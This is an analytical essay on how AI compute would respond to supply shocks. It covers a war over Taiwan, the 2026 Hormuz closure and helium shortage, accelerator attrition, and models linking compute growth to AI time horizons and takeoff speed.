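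TSMC's current projects show how quickly it can build chip plants in good conditions, with its own engineers, its usual suppliers and machines on order. In October 2026 it announced an extra plant in Tainan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. In Arizona the second building is complete, but installing the machines and starting production will take most of another year.

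After a war, chipmakers would all want the same machines at once, and ASML builds only a few dozen of the most advanced ones a year. Engineers may be even scarcer. Taiwanese staff have helped start up and run the Arizona plant, and a war could kill engineers like them or trap them in Taiwan.

### How long recovery would take

*Taiwan war timelines* quotes two estimates of how long a disruption would last, which differ by a factor of nine. The first, from a 2023 review of Davidson's report, is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The second is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

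The 20-month estimate measures TSMC's technical lead over its rivals in 2023. It leaves out the time a rival would need to build enough factories to make as many chips as TSMC. If Samsung or Intel matched TSMC's technology tomorrow, its existing factories could fill only a small part of TSMC's orders.

The estimate of 15 years seems too pessimistic for a war confined to Taiwan. Taiwanese companies have 68% of the chip manufacturing market, according to CFR, so about a third belongs to other companies, whose plants are mostly outside Taiwan. Output would fall to the level of the early 2000s only if many of those plants stopped too, because of a wider war or a lack of Taiwanese parts and customers.

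An illustrative calculation shows what each estimate requires. Suppose a share s of pre-war output survives outside Taiwan and then grows by a fraction g each year. Output returns to its old level after

T = ln(1/s) / ln(1 + g)

years.

| Growth in output per year | Years to recover from 10% | Years to recover from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| 44% | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 300% | 1.7 | 1.2 |

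The 10% starting level roughly matches the share of leading-edge chips that TSMC doesn't make. The 20% level is based on the assumptions that accelerators used half of all leading-edge capacity before the war, and that their buyers outbid phone makers and everyone else for what remains. Some of the remaining capacity couldn't be used right away, because a chip designed for TSMC's process needs a year or more of redesign before Samsung or Intel can make it.

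If output fell to 10% of its earlier level, it would have to quadruple every year to recover in 20 months, or grow by 17% a year to recover in 15 years. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, in peacetime and with all its engineers, and some of that may come from higher prices. Governments would spend enormous sums to speed up a recovery, but the shortage of machines and trained people would slow it. If the plants were destroyed, three to seven years seems a reasonable range for recovery. Even then, output would only be back at its old level, without the growth that would have happened in the meantime.

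The 20 months better fit a long blockade or a failed invasion that leaves the plants standing. A forecaster who simulates a war over Taiwan therefore needs separate probabilities that the plants are destroyed and that they survive. Averaging the delays from these two outcomes gives a figure that neither is likely to produce.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. This disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium. Natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Chip plants use helium to cool wafers and to surround them with an inert gas.

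In April, Epoch AI argued that high profit margins would keep AI chip production going even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. If Nvidia sells an accelerator for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%, it pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000. At an operating margin of 50%, TSMC spends half of that on making the chip. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, roughly 3% of its revenue, or about $300 per accelerator. Doubling the price of power would therefore add less than 1% to the price of the accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the plants.

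The evidence on helium was weaker. Epoch AI relied on experts who told The New York Times that chipmakers could outbid other users, and on South Korea's claim that its reserves would last until June. Epoch AI's writer said they were not an expert in war, oil or gas and had done the research quickly.

A two-week ceasefire in April did not end the Iran war. In August, six months after the war began, tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still down 90%, as Hilotin reports in *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint*. Iranian strikes in March also hit Ras Laffan, the complex that produces Qatar's helium. Qatar says it will take at least three years to restore the complex to full operation, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

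Taiwan was vulnerable because its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). By July, though, the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. By October, American helium exports had risen 70% and spot prices had tripled.

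Helium supply could not rise much to meet demand because most helium is a by-product of natural gas. Its output depends on investment in gas rather than on what helium users will pay, as Rami Shabaneh of the Saudi research centre KAPSARC points out in a study reported by Okaz's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يضغط على «الهيليوم».. و«هرمز» يكشف هشاشة السوق*. Other users had to receive less for chipmakers to get enough. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* reports that one supplier cut a University of Chicago laboratory to half of its previous year's helium. The laboratory uses helium to cool magnets for research on cancer drugs and Alzheimer's disease, and its staff had to consider which machine to give up.

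There is little evidence that the helium shortage has harmed chipmakers. In November a chemist told Marketplace (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026) that she had heard of no plants shutting down. Polar Semiconductor, in Minnesota, reported that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. SK Hynix, which makes memory for accelerators, had said earlier in the year that the shortage had almost no chance of affecting it.

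Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC's revenue from July to September was $46.7 billion, up 41% on a year earlier and above the company's forecast. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the record profit to demand for AI. TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%, which the company blamed mainly on the cost of starting a new production process. These figures rule out a severe interruption, though they don't show how much TSMC would have sold without the war. So far, Epoch AI's forecast for the chip plants has been right.

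### Gulf data centres and Gulf money

Iran also attacked data centres directly. By early April its drones and missiles had hit sites belonging to Oracle and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, interrupting some AWS services. These data centres were not built for AI, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. Its first stage was to have more than 1 gigawatt of power capacity, and the eventual goal for the site was 5 gigawatts.

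The danger of attack could make investors cancel projects in the Gulf even without a direct hit. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, because its workforce is small and power costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Developers could build elsewhere, though suitable sites with grid connections are limited. This would delay some compute until developers found new sites, whereas losing a chip plant would remove compute that no data centre could replace.

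Higher energy prices would hurt planned data centres in Europe and Asia more than existing ones. An Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for more than $15,000. Its owner would keep it running through almost any rise in electricity prices, but a company still deciding whether to build a data centre might not accept a 10–20% increase in total costs. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its gas prices stayed stable.

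Epoch AI considered a loss of Gulf funding the most important direct risk. Reported Gulf commitments to AI came to about $300 billion, and the sovereign wealth funds of four Gulf states held more than $5 trillion. Much of this wealth comes from oil. About 20 million barrels a day used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and in April pipelines around it carried only a little over 5 million. With less oil income, Gulf states could have less to invest in AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which were reportedly planning to sell shares to the public.

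However, Saudi Arabia and the UAE said in March that they would not change their investment strategies. Gulf investment in AI was tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas total AI capital spending was heading for $1 trillion, much of it from the profits of large American technology companies. The pressure on Gulf finances had also eased by November. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that oil exports were recovering, although ship traffic remained about 65% below normal. A fall in Gulf funding would affect young AI companies that need outside money much more than it would affect total chip spending.

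### When money can overcome a shortage

AI chipmakers came through the helium shortage because the remaining supply exceeded their needs and they could outbid other users. The closure removed about a third of world supply. The whole chip industry uses between a fifth and a quarter, so the remaining two-thirds could cover its needs about three times over. Because the price was high, the users who went short were mostly those with less money.

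If Taiwan's plants stopped, about a tenth of the world's supply of leading-edge wafers would remain. Assuming AI accelerators had been using half of the original supply, their makers would have only a fifth as many wafers as before, even if they bought all that remained. Higher bids would raise the price but would not increase chip production until new plants opened.

Davidson's growth equation includes operations per dollar, which falls both when an input such as helium becomes more expensive and when Taiwan's plants are lost. The effect of a more expensive input is small, and a modeller could ignore it. Losing Taiwan's plants limits new compute to a small amount, however much anyone spends. A model that represents a war over Taiwan only as a price increase would let rich AI companies avoid the shortage by spending more, so it also needs a cap on new accelerators that rises as other plants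 open.

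## What remains of the installed compute stock when chip production stops

If deliveries of new accelerators stopped, AI companies would still have the ones already in their data centres. The installed compute stock, meaning the total computing power of all accelerators in working order, follows a simple equation:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − attrition) + new production

Attrition is the share of the stock that breaks or that owners retire each year. A halt cuts new production to zero or nearly zero. Its effect depends on how fast the stock had been growing and how long accelerators last.

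### A young stock

Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). An accelerator that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100 counts as 2.3 H100e. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million H100e were in use if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

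Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled roughly every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. In January 2026 Epoch AI put growth since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023, at 3.3 times a year (a seven-month doubling). For Nvidia's chips alone, it found growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019, a doubling time of about ten months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also assumes a doubling time of about ten months for the world stock.

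Suppose the world began 2026 with 20 million H100e, lost 10% of them during the year and ended it with 50 million. The original stock would have shrunk to 18 million, so factories would have delivered 32 million. Only 2 million of those would have replaced losses, and the other 30 million would have expanded the stock.

A stock that grows this fast is necessarily young. If it doubles every D months and few chips have broken, the share less than x months old is

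1 − 2^(−x/D)

When the installed stock doubles every nine months, 60% of it is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. The stock was even younger in 2025, after two years of faster growth. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 16.5 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025, 70% of them in the previous 12 months and 94% in the previous 24. The true shares are slightly lower, because the data begin in 2022 and leave out older chips.

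A halt would therefore stop growth at once, but most of the chips would have years of use left.

### How long accelerators last

The best public evidence on physical failure comes from large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest model on about 16,000 H100s. During one 54-day period, faulty accelerators interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed an accelerator, Meta would have lost accelerators at a rate of about 9% a year. The real loss was probably lower, since technicians can restart or repair some faulty units. But these chips were nearly new and older ones may fail more often, so 10% a year seems a reasonable guess for a stock that ages during a halt.

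Owners also retire accelerators that still work to replace them with newer chips, though electricity costs alone rarely justify this. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A company that has a full data centre and can't get more electricity for it can therefore roughly triple its computing power by replacing A100s with B200s. Newer chips also take over the most demanding work. The median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, though owners usually move the chip to other tasks.

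If chip production stopped, this economic retirement would nearly stop too, because no newer chips would arrive to replace old ones. Owners might still swap in the last few deliveries, but after that, removing an old accelerator would leave its slot empty. Rental prices for old accelerators would probably also rise. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of an accelerator rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though the world stock was growing at nearly its fastest pace ever in absolute terms.

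GATE's depreciation rate of about 30% a year includes this retirement, so a modeller who sets chip production to zero but leaves the rate unchanged will make the stock shrink much too fast.

### Accounting depreciation

Companies spread the cost of an accelerator over its expected useful life when they calculate their profits. A $40,000 accelerator costs $10,000 a year on a four-year schedule and about $6,700 on a six-year one. The longer schedule raises reported profit in the early years but doesn't affect how well the accelerator works.

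Large technology companies lengthened their depreciation schedules as servers lasted longer. Amazon went from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the American housing collapse, called the longer schedules a kind of fraud. He estimated that they would lead big technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that old chips remain valuable. New software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and demand is strong for inference (running a trained model to answer users). SiliconANGLE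 also argued that accelerators, like ordinary processors, stay useful for much longer than critics claim.

Both sides were arguing about how quickly newer chips make old ones unprofitable. If no newer chips came, Burry's reason for shorter depreciation schedules would mostly disappear. Either way, company accounts are a poor basis for forecasting attrition, because an accelerator with a book value of zero may still run for years.

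### A twenty-month halt

An illustrative calculation shows what a halt does to the stock. It uses a ten-month doubling, 10% attrition a year and a total halt of 20 months, the time that one estimate in the previous section gives for other companies to catch up with TSMC. After T months, the share of the original stock still working is

(1 − attrition)^(T/12)

If the stock loses 10% of its chips each year, 0.9^(20/12), or 84%, of it remains after 20 months. On trend, the stock would have doubled twice in that time, to 4 times its starting level. Although the world would have lost only 16% of its chips, it would therefore have just 21% of the compute in a smooth projection.

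If compute doubles every nine months, the latest rate, the trend reaches 4.7 times the starting level, while the halt still leaves 0.84 times that level, or 18% of the trend. The gap could be wider for some uses, because counting in H100e understates the value of the chips that would not arrive. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because newer accelerators also have better memory and faster links between chips.

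If the stock resumed its ten-month doubling immediately after the halt, it would run 22.5 months behind its old path, with 20 months due to the halt itself and 2.5 months to making up for broken chips. A moderate error in estimating attrition would therefore change the estimated delay by only a month or two.

Some production would continue in many halts. The table below assumes that production drops to a fixed share of its pre-halt level and stays there for 20 months. Just before the halt, factories are delivering chips at a rate of about 94% of the existing stock per year with a ten-month doubling, or about 103% with a nine-month doubling. The starting stock is set to 1.

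| Production during the halt | Stock after 20 months (ten-month doubling) | Stock after 20 months (nine-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% of the earlier level | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| 100%, but no longer growing | 2.27 | 2.41 |
| Normal growth | 4.00 | 4.67 |

About a tenth of normal chip production is enough to replace broken chips and keep the installed stock constant. Losing Taiwan would leave roughly that share of leading-edge wafer production. The stock could then stay about constant if accelerators got their usual share of the wafers and other companies could package the chips. If all factories kept running but stopped expanding, the world would lose nearly half of the compute it would otherwise have had.

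Attrition matters much more in a long halt, such as one that follows the destruction of Taiwan's plants. The next table shows the share of the stock that remains after a total halt.

| Attrition per year | 20 months | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The last row uses GATE's rate, which after five years leaves less than a third of the stock that 10% attrition leaves. The constant rate is a simplification, because after five years without production even the newest accelerator is five years old. Nobody has run modern accelerators in such numbers for that long, so the right-hand column is the least certain.

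If the installed stock kept doubling every ten months, it would grow 64-fold in five years. However, Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centres may not keep growing so quickly after 2026. If growth would have slowed anyway, a long halt in chip production would mean less lost compute than the extrapolation implies.

### Inventories and repairs

The stock in use would keep growing for a while after production stopped, as owners installed chips they had already bought. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million were probably not yet in service. Assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and installation, 16 million were in use. If production had stopped then and owners had installed all the rest, about 16.8 million would still have been working after 20 months, with attrition of 10% a year. However, a war would trap any accelerators still in Taiwan, and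 chips also sit in warehouses when data centres lack electricity.

Manufacturers sometimes hold stocks of unsold chips. According to IFP, an American think tank, Nvidia had built about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, mostly equivalent to H100s in raw speed. It then reportedly paused production to wait for Chinese import approvals. Nvidia could sell such chips elsewhere in an emergency, but they make up only about 1% of the world total.

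Repairs would become more worthwhile as replacements got scarcer. Technicians could take power supplies, cables and cooling parts from dead servers to keep others running. But high-bandwidth memory shares a package with the processor, so a failed stack usually means replacing the whole accelerator.

### Moving chips to research

A company can also move accelerators from inference to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If its stock fell to 0.84 of the starting level, raising the research share from 50% to 60% would keep research compute where it was. Moving everything to research at the start of the halt would double research compute, which equals nine months of recent growth. But it would shut down the products that earn OpenAI's revenue, so a smaller shift is much more likely.

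A leading developer could also rent compute from others. The five best-equipped AI developers had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than half of the world's compute in use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of the total Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Anthropic gained that compute without any new chips, though xAI gave up the same amount.

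Pooling compute on a larger scale would need few participants. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the world's accelerators are in the United States. If the American government somehow put all 16 million H100e then in use worldwide into one project, the project would have about nine times as much compute as OpenAI had, or several times as much using only the American share.

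Such a project would face serious obstacles. The accelerators are of many types and sit in data centres far apart, which makes it hard to use them together in a single training run. Many also run advertising systems and other services that their owners would be reluctant to close. Long rental contracts would cause further delay, since they let developers such as OpenAI keep their current chips for several years. Smaller experiments don't need all their accelerators in one place, so research could use scattered chips more easily than a single large training run could.

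## How slower compute growth slows AI progress

A chip shortage delays AI only as far as AI progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) concludes that if compute grew half as fast, METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate would also grow half as fast. This result describes a gradual slowdown, and a sudden stop in chip deliveries works differently. The result also assumes that AI systems can't make up for missing chips by doing more of the research.

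### From compute growth to time horizons

The first of their two equations links the time horizon Y to algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is effective compute, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

rate of change of A = k × A^(1−b) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much more progress comes from more experiments. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research more than people do.

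Writing g( ) for a growth rate, the first equation gives

g(Y) = s × [g(C) + g(A)]

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Dividing the second equation by A gives

g(A) = k × E^λ / A^b

More experiments raise the top of this fraction, and better algorithms raise the bottom. If the top rises faster, algorithmic progress speeds up until the bottom catches up. If the bottom rises faster, progress slows. Growth therefore settles at the rate where both rise equally fast, which is g(A) = (λ/b) × g(E). If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

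g(Y) = s × (1 + λ/b) × g(compute)

Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth only if s stays constant. From 2019 to 2025, compute grew at a steady rate and the time horizon doubled about every seven months, so s must have been roughly constant. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it will remain so.

Leaving researchers out of the model makes little difference to its results for a gradual slowdown. Another version includes them and assumes that labour accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, an estimate for OpenAI. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The cut is 50% again if hiring slows as much as compute does, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both.

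The bigger weakness is that compute, staff and spending grew together in those years, so the historical record can't show which of them lengthened the time horizon. The proportional rule therefore depends heavily on the second equation being right.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developers used nearly the same algorithms for every model but very different amounts of compute. If s is constant, a plot of time horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. They measured Llama time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the rest from benchmark scores.

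A single slope fitted the 30 data points well across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with an R squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, the trend flattened for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size and used its compute inefficiently. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model, R squared rose to 0.949.

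Some flattening remained, and a slightly curved line fits even better. In the forecast described below, using the curve lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

The test supports only the first equation, because it measures how the time horizon changes when developers train a larger model with the same algorithms. It can't show whether researchers with fewer chips for experiments would find better algorithms more slowly, which is the disputed part.

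### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI. They estimated its past compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and its future compute from the company's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than it otherwise would.

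A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it starts. Suppose compute growth falls to a third of its old rate. A milestone that was due one year after the slowdown started would take three years, a delay of two, and one that was due after two years would take six, a delay of four.

Time horizons have since grown faster than the forecast assumed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's 2026 measurements, in which the time horizon doubled every four to seven months. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would double about six times between late 2025 and 2029. At four months, six doublings would take two years, and the one-month horizon would arrive around the end of 2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown would then come too late to delay the one-month horizon, though it could still delay longer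 ones.

The newer data also cast doubt on the proportional rule. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the growth rate by 75%, so the rule implies that compute growth also rose by 75%. But Epoch AI estimates that worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. A leading company's own compute may have grown faster than the world's. If it didn't, something else lengthened the time horizon, such as better training methods or AI help with research, and the ratio from 2018–2025 is an unreliable guide to later years.

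### When compute suddenly stops growing

If compute stopped growing, the time horizon would still grow for the first year or two, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms with their existing chips. The proportional rule, taken literally, is too pessimistic about this period, because it implies that the time horizon would stop growing as soon as compute did.

The rule holds only after algorithmic progress has settled at its new rate. If λ is 1, about half of the adjustment happens within one doubling time of experimental compute, which is months when compute is growing quickly. The adjustment takes longer when compute grows more slowly. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress keeps slowing indefinitely.

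With experimental compute frozen, the second equation has an exact solution:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + b × g × t)^(1/b)

Here g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at the start of the halt. For example, if algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, g is ln 3.5, or 1.25. With b set to 1, algorithms after 20 months would be 1 + 1.25 × 1.67, or about 3.1, times as efficient as at the start, compared with 8.1 times without the halt. Researchers would need 20 months to make the progress that normally takes 11.

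These figures are sensitive to the inputs. With b at 0.5, the gain during the halt is 4.2 times, and with b at 2 it is 2.3 times. The estimate of 3.5 times a year is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Losing a tenth of the chips each year to attrition matters less. With λ at 1, it lowers the gain from 3.1 to 2.9 times. Also with λ at 1, a company that doubled its experimental compute on the first day by taking chips away from customers would gain 5.2 times, well short of 8.1.

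Training compute would stop growing too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45, so a 3.1-fold gain in algorithms would multiply the time horizon by only 1.7 (3.1^0.45). If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown 7.2-fold in 20 months.

A company could still train a larger model by using chips that normally run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. OpenAI could therefore have tripled its final training compute by giving up less than a quarter of its experiments. With a fixed number of chips, this would help only once or twice.

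### Can AI researchers replace missing compute?

Some researchers think AI progress could accelerate even without new chips, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The result would be a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning self-reinforcing progress from better algorithms alone. AI researchers could compensate for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. Sceptics reply that researchers must eventually test their ideas at large scale, which takes a lot of compute.

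The disagreement is largely about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If it is above 1, research effort can grow without limit as labour grows, even with fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and labour and compute start out equally important, an unlimited supply of researchers would only double research effort.

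Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. The four companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

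But frontier models also grew, and researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this by counting experiments near the size of the frontier model instead of raw compute, their estimate of the elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

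The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The 10% figure for final training runs in the same year suggests that companies may use far more compute for experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed.

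Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the results, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much a better AI model raises research productivity. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With compute and human labour fixed, they calculate that progress would keep accelerating if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% for each of the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025, and the staff probably overestimated the benefit. The feedback from better AI to faster research therefore seems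 too weak at present to keep progress accelerating, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

Tadepalli gives higher odds for a software-only explosion, which occurs in 49% of simulated draws with fixed compute and human labour. Such an explosion requires AI both to take on more kinds of research task and to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do. The return on research effort has to exceed 1 for each. The estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error.

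However, Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. A halt in chip deliveries would cause these shortages, so 49% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that software progress would accelerate during a halt. The condition also concerns the long run, and an acceleration that takes many years to build up would help little during a 20-month halt.

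The next table extends the earlier illustration to a 20-month halt with different degrees of substitution. It sets b and λ to 1 and assumes that AI does all the research labour from the first day and that the amount of this labour grows with algorithmic efficiency.

| Compute and research labour | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 8.1 times | 7.2 times |
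| Halt, labour fully replaces experimental compute | 8.1 times | 2.6 times |
| Halt, labour counts for two-thirds of research effort | 4.9 times | 2.1 times |
| Halt, labour cannot replace experimental compute | 3.1 times | 1.7 times |

Even full substitution leaves the time horizon far below its trend, because better algorithms also have to make up for the missing training compute. That would require algorithms to improve much faster than before the halt. For a halt in the next year or two, an efficiency gain of 3.1 to 4.9 times seems most plausible, since AI doesn't yet do all the research.

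Some of that gain might be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, AI capabilities would eventually stop improving until more compute arrived. But researchers may have favoured algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. During a long halt, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have.

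### Stopping research while chips keep arriving

A government order to stop AI development would have the opposite effect of a chip shortage. Research would stop while chips kept arriving, as also happens when AI companies pause their own work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper on pacing AI, provides a formula for how quickly a company would catch up afterwards. It starts from this equation:

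research speed = productivity at the current capability level × (research compute)^ε

The exponent ε measures how much research speeds up with more compute. Because productivity depends only on the capability already reached, every milestone requires a fixed total of (research compute)^ε, added up over time. A company that stops research falls behind on this total and makes up the difference later, when it has more compute. If compute grows at rate G and research stops at time z for d years, a milestone due at time t₀ arrives at time t, where

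e^(γt) = e^(γt₀) + e^(γz) × (e^(γd) − 1), with γ = ε × G

Suppose compute doubles every year, ε is 1 and research stops from year 2 to year 3. The formula becomes 2^t = 2^t₀ + 4. A milestone due just after year 2 slips to year 3, but one due in year 4 slips only to year 4.32. The company resumes with twice the compute it had when it stopped, so it makes up most of the lost year.

Gan assumes that compute grows without interruption, but the same research equation can describe a one-year supply halt. If compute stays constant for that year while research continues, and then resumes its old growth rate, the milestone due at year 4 arrives at about year 4.73. Milestones due soon after the halt begins are barely delayed, because the existing chips are still in use. After the halt, the compute stock remains a year behind its old path, so the delay to distant milestones approaches one year.

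The table gives arrival times for both kinds of halt. It also includes results for an ε of 0.5, the value in Gan's scenario. At that value, doubling the speed of research takes four times as much compute.

| Original date | Research stops, ε = 1 | Compute freezes, ε = 1 | Research stops, ε = 0.5 | Compute freezes, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after year 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Year 3 | 3.58 | 3.39 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
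| Year 4 | 4.32 | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.45 |
| Year 6 | 6.09 | 6.94 | 6.28 | 6.74 |

With an ε of 0.5, the research halt delays the year-4 milestone slightly more than the supply halt does, but the supply halt clearly delays the year-6 milestone more. The research halt therefore delays AGI more if AGI was only months away, and the supply halt does if it was many years away.

Halting research also makes takeoff faster, while halting compute growth makes it slower. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, compute doubles every six months and takeoff lasts 18 months. If research stops for a year just as takeoff is about to begin, takeoff ends only 5.2 months later than it would have, so it takes about 11 months once research resumes. If compute freezes for that year instead, the same equation gives a takeoff of about 25 months. The two takeoffs end within two months of each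 other, but people would have less than half as long to respond to the faster one.

This catch-up depends on companies continuing to buy chips while they aren't allowed to use them for research. If investors cancelled the orders, research would stop and compute would stop growing. A year-long halt would then delay every later milestone by a full year, without changing how long takeoff lasts.

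## What an AI investment crash would do

In an investment crash, chip factories could still deliver, but their customers couldn't or wouldn't pay. This differs from a factory shutdown, which leaves AI companies with money but no chips to buy. How far orders would fall in a crash depends on where the customers' money comes from.

### Who pays for the chips

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company Alphabet own most of the world's AI compute. Analysts call them hyperscalers because their data-centre businesses are so large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending at all of them except Oracle. The total was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and the four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. These figures come from the companies' own reports and include some spending unrelated to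 AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

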